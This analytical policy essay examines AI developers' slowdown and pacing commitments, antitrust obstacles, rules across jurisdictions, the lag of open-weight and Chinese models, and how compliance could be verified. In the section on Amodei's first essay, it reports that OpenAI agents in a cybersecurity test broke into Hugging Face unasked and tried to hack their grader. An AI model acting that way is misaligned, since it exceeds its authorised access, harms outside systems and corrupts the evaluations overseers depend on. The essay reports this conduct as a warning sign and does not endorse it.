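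On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI's ability to improve itself for a leap in its Gemini models. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation around the same time, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports no matching delay from any of them. It is too early to tell whether a rival will match the delay or take advantage of it.

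### What the companies' policies say about careless rivals

The three best-known American developers have each written down what they might do if competitors are less careful:

| Policy | What happens if a rival is less careful | Limits on that response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | Anthropic will still "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fall behind | It may loosen this only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's reckless development, and after consulting governments |
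| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None in the clause itself |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" | It must confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
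| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | Anthropic no longer promises to pause whatever others do | It still expects to delay if it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic's policy is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The OpenAI quotation comes from the company's announcement of its framework.

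The first version of Anthropic's policy came closest to a promise to pause alone. The second let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was already creating the danger, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to it. In the third, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer while others moved ahead "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic's June 2026 offer to pause only if its competitors verifiably did the same rests on similar reasoning.

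OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Its promise to stay more protective than the rival sets a minimum standard, though a low one if the rival is reckless. Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest, since it doesn't specify how many organizations, or which ones, must adopt similar protocols.

The timing of the exceptions complicates the argument for a race to the top. Anthropic added its exception in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI published theirs within the next six months. If the spread of safety frameworks is evidence that other companies follow Anthropic's good example, the spread of exceptions may be evidence that they also copy its less good decisions. Alternatively, all three companies may have been responding to the same competitive pressure.

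### How conditions deter a breach, and how they unravel

If a developer commits to hold back only as long as its rival does, a breach becomes less attractive to the rival because it would end restraint the rival benefits from. Suppose two companies each earn 10 a month while both hold back. If one secretly races, it earns 14 a month until the other finds out and races too, after which each earns 7.

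Over a year, a company that keeps its promise earns 120. If its rival has promised to pace whatever happens, the company can earn 168 by breaking its own promise. If the rival's promise is conditional and the rival discovers the breach after three months, the company earns 14 a month for three months and 7 a month for the other nine, a total of 105, which is less than it would earn by complying. If discovery takes six months, cheating earns 126. The rival's threat therefore deters cheating only if discovery takes no more than a little over five months.

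OpenAI's conditions weaken the threat. Confirming the facts takes time, and a company that promises to keep stronger safeguards than the cheat can't respond in full. If the milder response leaves the cheat with 9 a month instead of 7, cheating earns 123 even when the rival discovers it after three months. A rival that keeps most of its safeguards makes a breach less dangerous but also more likely. The companies also describe what they "may", "might" or "could" do, so it is hard for a rival to predict their response.

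With more companies, the same conditions can destroy an agreement that nearly everyone wants to keep. Suppose five companies test each new model for three months. Company A will continue only if all four others do, B needs three others, C needs two, D needs one, and E has no conditions. If E stops after a change of management, A has only three partners, so it stops too. That leaves B with two partners, so B stops. C then has only D, so it stops, and D stops because it has no partners left.

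If B had needed two others instead of three, the collapse would have stopped after A, and B, C and D would have carried on. Companies are therefore safer stating how many competitors must comply, and requiring no more than they need. Most published clauses make that number hard to work out, so a company may not know whose departure would release its competitors.

### From a staff letter to Amodei's first essay

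AI company employees asked for a coordinated slowdown before their employers did. In July 2026 they published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures by July 29, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). According to Notebookcheck, the signatories were preparing for a slowdown and did not ask anyone to stop immediately. They worried that if AI came to do AI research, human working speed would no longer limit the pace. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

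That month, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described an industry that believed a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no single developer could risk slowing down alone. Some proposals for common rules already existed. Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had suggested an industry-funded, federally supervised standards body to test models before release. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that the body's voluntary reviews could eventually have become binding.

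In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

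The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the whole internet. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. In his view, researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

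Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic took only the first by itself:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that they can verify its commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

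The second step can't achieve much without the third. Berkowitz quotes Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. By November he estimated that this lead was rarely more than six to 12 months, less than the year or two he hopes to gain.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the shortfall is much larger. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious about a deal, and to resume only if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

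### A 14-day wait, and a longer one by law

In the second essay, on November 30, Amodei turned to legislation. The proposal has five principles, which apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test models and can block a release or a training run.
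- Embedded evaluators work inside every company.
- Companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one.
- An agency blocks models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter post on the essay. During those 14 days, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period may grow. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary steps as experiments, so the company could end one without breaking a permanent promise.

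Suppose again that a developer produces a new generation every six months, and that the wait holds up all work on the next one. If it waits 14 days and an equally fast rival doesn't wait, the rival gains a full generation in about seven years. With a 60-day wait the rival needs about two years, and with a 90-day wait about a year and a half. A leader can easily accept the 14-day wait alone, but either longer wait could erase a three-month lead within a year. In practice the leader would lose less ground than this, since staff and older models can keep working during the wait, but for the same reason the wait would also do less to slow development.

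Anthropic gave up more with its other steps. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the systems that detect misuse, and Constantin reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to alignment, security and safeguards, following dozens who moved earlier. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors didn't treat the announcement as a great sacrifice. They may have been relieved that the company was taking care, or may have expected rules that would suit it.

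### Agreement from rivals, on different terms

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the first essay appeared. Hassabis replied that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* that a slowdown was impossible because Musk would never slow down. Musk's post did not refute this, since endorsing a slowdown committed him to almost nothing.

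On the day of the second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence can exceed human ability, and to raise the limits only as safeguards improve. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh (2026), in a second post titled *AI*, contrasts this with Amodei's plan, which would let a government agency stop a training run.

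Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The three companies therefore support slowing down in general but disagree about who should enforce it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that people outside Anthropic responded coldly to the second essay.

### Who should decide?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that commercial ambition comes first. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei wrote the first essay, all the proposals would benefit it, and it could revise them once they got in its way. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing, which went ahead in November. Altman, by contrast, had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too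 much safety work to do.

Karpf mainly objects to the industry designing its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can fine them heavily. Evaluators a company can dismiss are closer to the auditors at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at their client Enron.

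The second essay partly answers this. Amodei now wants Congress to require evaluators and to give an agency power over training, and a company could not revoke either measure. He also argues that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only to protect itself from stricter rules would be unlikely to ask for this. But Anthropic would still have an advantage if Congress made its competitors adopt practices it already follows, and Karpf's question about who writes the rules remains open.

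David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and was previously the White House's AI czar, accuses the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning they want rules that serve their own interests. In September he dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. In November he added that large companies could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, while developers of small custom models could not.

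The plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would be exempt. How much this helps them depends on where Congress sets the threshold and whether a small company that customizes a frontier model counts as a frontier developer. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Exempting small developers answers Sacks's objection but does not reduce the danger from these models.

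In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) writes that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval process. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it isn't enough on its own. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less from risking a catastrophe than from selling a faulty product.

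Anthropic's delay partly meets Sacks's challenge to go first, but it doesn't show that the company's motives are pure, because a company can want both a safer industry and rules that favor it. It is more useful to ask whether the rules would make sense if a different company had proposed them.

### The antitrust obstacle

According to Constantin, Sacks told the companies that the simplest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. Such an agreement might be illegal under American law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually find deals to limit output illegal without asking whether they had good effects. Courts could see a pact to build or release models more slowly as such a deal.

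Safety is not a reliable defense against an antitrust claim. An American engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and only Congress can make exceptions.

A company is still allowed to slow down by itself, even if it expects others to follow. Competitors can usually work together to develop technical safety standards and lobby for a law. A conditional commitment is more awkward, because "we will pause if you do" sounds a lot like an offer to make a deal.

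On September 18, 2026, six days after the first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers would have to show that the executives made an agreement rather than reaching similar opinions separately. A statement like "I agree with Dario" is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case may make the companies' lawyers wary of further talks.

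Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Each may be right about part of the problem, because a company can admit evaluators or strengthen its security on its own, but companies that agree to limit their pace of development take a real legal risk. Sacks opposes a waiver and told the companies to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel".

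In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which kinds of cooperation the government would not challenge, but they still could not disguise price-fixing as safety work. Guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the September case.

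The US government could also grant an antitrust exemption and supervise it closely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate under official oversight, with some protection from antitrust claims. A similar arrangement would let AI companies discuss a limit on the pace of development with officials present.

A law requiring each company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies could comply without agreeing on anything. Amodei gives a simpler reason for wanting one: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws. California may act before Congress. Its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own AI "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen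 AI guardrails*.

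## How much do jurisdictions with later or weaker rules undo?

A law can bind every developer within its reach, but governments have passed different laws on different dates. None of the main laws limits how fast companies develop AI, so companies' responses to them are only a rough guide to how they would respond to one that did.

### Binding rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Dates |
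|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any developer offering such a model in the EU | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026; older models have until August 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Developers and users of AI for these purposes | Manage risks, keep records, provide human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
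| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
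| China, generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Pass a security assessment and register algorithms, if the service can influence public opinion | Since August 15, 2023 |
| China, planned AI legislation | Not settled | Safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle | No date |

The EU's obligations for developers took effect a year before they could be enforced. The European Commission could not investigate developers, order changes or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

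The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the deadlines for high-risk uses. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this delay among the package's main changes. The delay did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the package was still under negotiation.

California, New York and Illinois regulate largely the same companies, so New York's later start makes little difference. A developer that has published a framework for California can probably adapt it for New York. The newer laws are also stricter in places. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as the first that any state has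 required.

China's current rules apply to what the public can use, so they don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. In November 2026 the country's planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation but gave no date.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a House bill that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A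 safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to survive November's midterm elections but thinks the elections could bring a federal standard. An override without equivalent federal duties could weaken all three state laws at once, and developers would not have to relocate to benefit.

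### Moving the company or its training

A developer gains little by moving its headquarters if the law applies to what it sells. The EU's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. OpenAI could move from San Francisco to Dubai and still have to give the Commission the same documents.

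There is no well-known case of a leading developer moving to escape an AI safety law. This is only weak evidence that developers would stay under stricter rules, because publishing a safety framework is much cheaper than relocating a company. A pacing rule also could not be enforced through a law on sales if a developer trained a model abroad and used it only to build the next one.

Training is also easier to move than a company. The Chinese companies that rented advanced chips in foreign data centers could keep their engineers at home. If a rule applied only to data centers inside the coalition, developers there could do the same, so the rule would have to apply to the developer that controls the training run, wherever the data center is.

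### Selling from abroad

A large market can impose conditions on foreign sellers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale, which matters most when a company has few European assets from which to collect a fine.

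Using these powers requires staff, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules despite American opposition to international regulation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

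A foreign developer can respond to strict rules in one market by changing its product everywhere, changing it only in that market, or withholding it there. The best-known examples of withholding involve privacy and competition law. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, citing competition rules. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in 2025, withheld rights to the models from companies and individuals based in the EU.

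Withholding a product protects local users from harms such as bad advice or misuse of their data, but it does much less against dangers that cross borders. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, European hospitals are exposed wherever the attacker bought access.

### Do strict rules spread or erode?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through markets without any treaty. If a company needs its European customers and separate versions of its product would cost too much, it follows the European rule everywhere. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) calls Brussels the world's top AI regulator. But the Brussels effect requires a product that is hard to split into regional versions as well as a large market.

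The scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows what happens when a product is easy to divide. In December 2025 Grok began generating thousands of sexualized images an hour without the consent of the people shown, some of whom were children. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026) describes how governments responded:

- Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok.
- Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation.
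- France widened an existing inquiry and raided the offices of X, the social network that hosts Grok.
- India demanded compliance reports.
- Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action.
- California's attorney general sent a cease-and-desist letter.

The European Commission ordered X to preserve documents, then opened a formal investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

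xAI responded by blocking the images in places where they were illegal. Just Security concludes that the global response failed, even in what it considers an easy case, and warns that the most permissive rules will set the floor. That is only partly right. Countries with strict laws did get a change within their borders. However, a user in a permissive country could still make an image of someone living in a strict one and send it anywhere.

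The scandal also led the EU to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate such images. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the ban as taking effect in December 2026, a year after the images began to spread.

A company can switch an image filter on or off by country, but it can't train a model slowly for Europe and quickly for everyone else. Safety work done during training therefore benefits users everywhere, as would a delay that European law imposed on a developer. Because the delay would affect the developer's sales worldwide, it would also cost much more than a filter and give the developer more reason to leave the European market. Bradford's mechanism is most promising for tests and safeguards that cost less than European sales are worth.

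The Digital Omnibus seems to only partly support the opposing argument, that governments weaken their rules to keep up with more permissive competitors. Its supporters justified it partly as protecting European competitiveness. But Raposo, who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only bought Brussels more time. The package also strengthened some rules. Besides the new ban, it gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose developers also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

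The American states have moved towards stricter rules, first with shorter reporting deadlines and then with audits, while politicians in Washington have tried to override them. So far, rules have not generally slid to the weakest level. But these laws place little burden on frontier developers, and competitive pressure on a government would be much stronger if its rules made domestic companies fall behind.

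### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets anyone download the model and run it on their own computers. Regulators can still impose rules on the developer. The EU AI Act, for instance, exempts open models from some paperwork but keeps the safety duties for the most powerful ones. But regulators can't recall the downloaded copies, and the developer can't supervise how people use them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, notes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist hostile prompts well.

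The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how little time outsiders may have to react. Moonshot announced the model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. British and American government testers, who had no authority over the release, published their first results on July 23, four days before that deadline, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network with no active defenders.

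Another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per attack. Nobody can cut off a user who does this with a downloaded copy, as a company could if it sold access to the model.

Many people outside China already use Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers about language models and found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that used a single model family. In 2026, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several families. The figures cover researchers, who like models they can inspect and modify, so other users may behave differently. Still, whether China allows these releases affects what people can do in countries with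 much stricter rules.

### How far behind are the followers?

The main estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier range from about three to ten months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two groups overlap heavily. Each estimate covers either general ability or a single skill. CAISI tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, across five fields. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and tracks cyber skills separately. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applied Epoch's method to Kimi K3. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports measurements of cyber skills by Britain's AI Security Institute.

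| Source and date | What it compared with the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models, overall | 3 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4, overall | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall | 4.4–5.3 |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Best open-weight models, cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 |

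Estimates of open models' lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide.

News coverage has sometimes suggested a smaller American lead than the measurements support. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That gap in scores is a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, because the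 last few points on a test can take months to gain.

In the most recent assessment, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on November 27 that Chinese models might come to trail by up to nine months, a wider gap than in earlier estimates. All these estimates use models that outsiders can test, but scaling01 suspects American companies were holding back their strongest models in July, which would make the real lead longer than the measured one.

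A lag can also be measured backward or forward. Most estimates measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. Looking forward, scaling01 estimated that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 and 8.8 months after its April launch, respectively. The forward lag matters more to a coalition planning a slowdown, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

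### How much of the progress is copying?

Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which the industry loosely calls distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as one way for China to make up for its shortage of computing power. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University, argues that the whole industry accepts the technique and that American companies are calling it theft.

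The most careful estimate is in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a developer needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. With a threefold saving, for example, a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power would perform as if it had about a third.

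Copying works better for some skills than others. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller Qwen model with about a fifth as many active parameters as R1. The smaller model scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3%, but only 49.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits as very uneven, and says most distillation is ordinary work such as cleaning up existing data.

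Long tasks are harder to copy because a model that has only imitated successful answers may not know how to recover from its own mistakes, so small errors accumulate. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) makes this point and concludes that it is still unclear how long the leaders' advantage will last. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the largest gains now come from reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Copied data helps such training get started, but on this view losing access to Western models would not set Chinese developers back much.

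They could still learn from the leaders in other ways. Researchers change jobs and read published papers, and a company that sees a rival succeed knows the approach is worth trying. Epoch points out that academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' speed comes from these sources together.

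### What a lead buys

Suppose a coalition leads an outsider by eight months, the lag CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4. On January 1, 2027, the coalition halves its speed while the outsider continues at full speed. If capability is measured in months of full-speed progress, the outsider starts at 0 and the coalition at 8.

The outsider gains half a month of progress on the coalition every month, so it draws level after 16 months, on May 1, 2028, when both are at 16. Without the slowdown, the coalition would have reached 16 on September 1, 2027, so the frontier arrives eight months late, a delay equal to the coalition's initial lead.

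Now suppose the outsider had relied on copying and now has less to copy, so it advances at 75% of full speed. It gains only a quarter of a month on the coalition each month and needs 32 months to catch up, on September 1, 2029. Both are then at 24, which the coalition would otherwise have reached on May 1, 2028, so the delay is 16 months, twice the lead.

In general, if the lead is L months, the coalition's speed is s and the outsider's speed is v (with full speed equal to 1), the outsider draws level after L/(v − s) months. The delay by then is L(1 − s)/(v − s) months. The table uses these formulas to compare slowdowns of different depths:

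| Coalition's speed | Full-speed outsider draws level after | Delay gained | 75%-speed outsider draws level after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 8 months | 10.7 months | 10.7 months |
| 50% | 16 months | 8 months | 32 months | 16 months |
| 60% | 20 months | 8 months | 53.3 months | 21.3 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 8 months | Never | 3 months a year, indefinitely |

If the outsider moves at full speed, the coalition delays the frontier by eight months, however much it slows down. This is the reasoning behind Amodei's warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. If the outsider is slower, a milder slowdown eventually gains more time because the coalition stays ahead for longer, but the delay builds up more slowly. After a year, a coalition at 75% speed has delayed the frontier by three months, and one at half speed by six. If the danger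 is close, the deeper slowdown may be better even though the lead runs out sooner.

An outsider that joins late does less damage than one that never joins, if it starts far enough behind. If the full-speed outsider accepts the half-speed rule after 12 months, an eight-month lead over it will have shrunk to two months, and a four-month lead will have disappeared.

All of this assumes constant speeds, a single scale of capability and an accurately measured lead. It also assumes that the outsider's speed doesn't depend on how far behind it is, although copying should become less useful as it approaches the frontier. Speeds might also change if AI accelerates AI research. Epoch notes that frontier companies can run more of the best models to speed up their own work. A coalition would give up part of this advantage by slowing down, and an outsider would gain it by catching up.

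Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to study the risks. If a coalition with an eight-month lead slowed to half speed, it could achieve a one-year delay only if the outsider advanced at no more than about 83% of full speed. For a two-year delay, the limit would be about 67%.

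## How quickly could a breach be detected?

Members of a coalition that agrees to slow down need to know that the others have slowed down too. As the calculation of the longest tolerable lag showed, a cheat gains less when its rivals find out sooner. An agreement on pacing might need to check four things, and some are much easier to see than others:

| What to verify | Signals | Who can see them | Time to notice a breach |
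|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in use | Chip shipments, data center construction, electricity use | Chip makers, power companies, governments | Days at a monitored site, months or longer at an undeclared one |
| Size of a training run | Records of what the chips are doing | The developer, its cloud provider, inspectors on site | Hours to days with continuous monitoring |
| Pace of internal progress | Internal test scores, research records, interviews | Employees and embedded evaluators | Several months to a year |
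| Safeguards before release | Tests on the finished model | The developer and outside testers | About two weeks, if the testers have access |

The times are rough estimates because no one has yet tried these checks under an AI agreement. The times in the last two rows are based on what evaluators achieved inside American companies in 2026.

### Counting chips and measuring training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This is far stricter than pacing, but a milder agreement could use the same checks.

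The checks start with chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them and they are expensive, specialized and made by few companies. Governments could track new chips from the factory. To find existing ones, they would combine company reports, supply records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections at short notice and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

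The treaty limits the size of unmonitored clusters because a larger cluster could breach it sooner. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years to reach the treaty's upper limit, but 10,000 chips would need only 28 hours. An inspector who visited a large data center once a month would probably arrive after such a run had finished. Detecting it in time would therefore require continuous monitoring, and Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors ongoing physical access at first. The inspectors would begin by checking whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

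A training run at today's frontier would be easier to catch in progress because inspectors would have weeks to notice it. Two months of training on 100,000 such chips comes to about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times the treaty's upper limit.

Breaches at undeclared sites would be harder to detect. A large data center takes a long time to build and uses a lot of electricity, so foreign governments might spot one before anyone trained a model there. But they could not tell from outside what its chips were doing, and AI training has no equivalent of the air samples that revealed the illegal CFC-11.

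### Why computing power becomes a weaker signal

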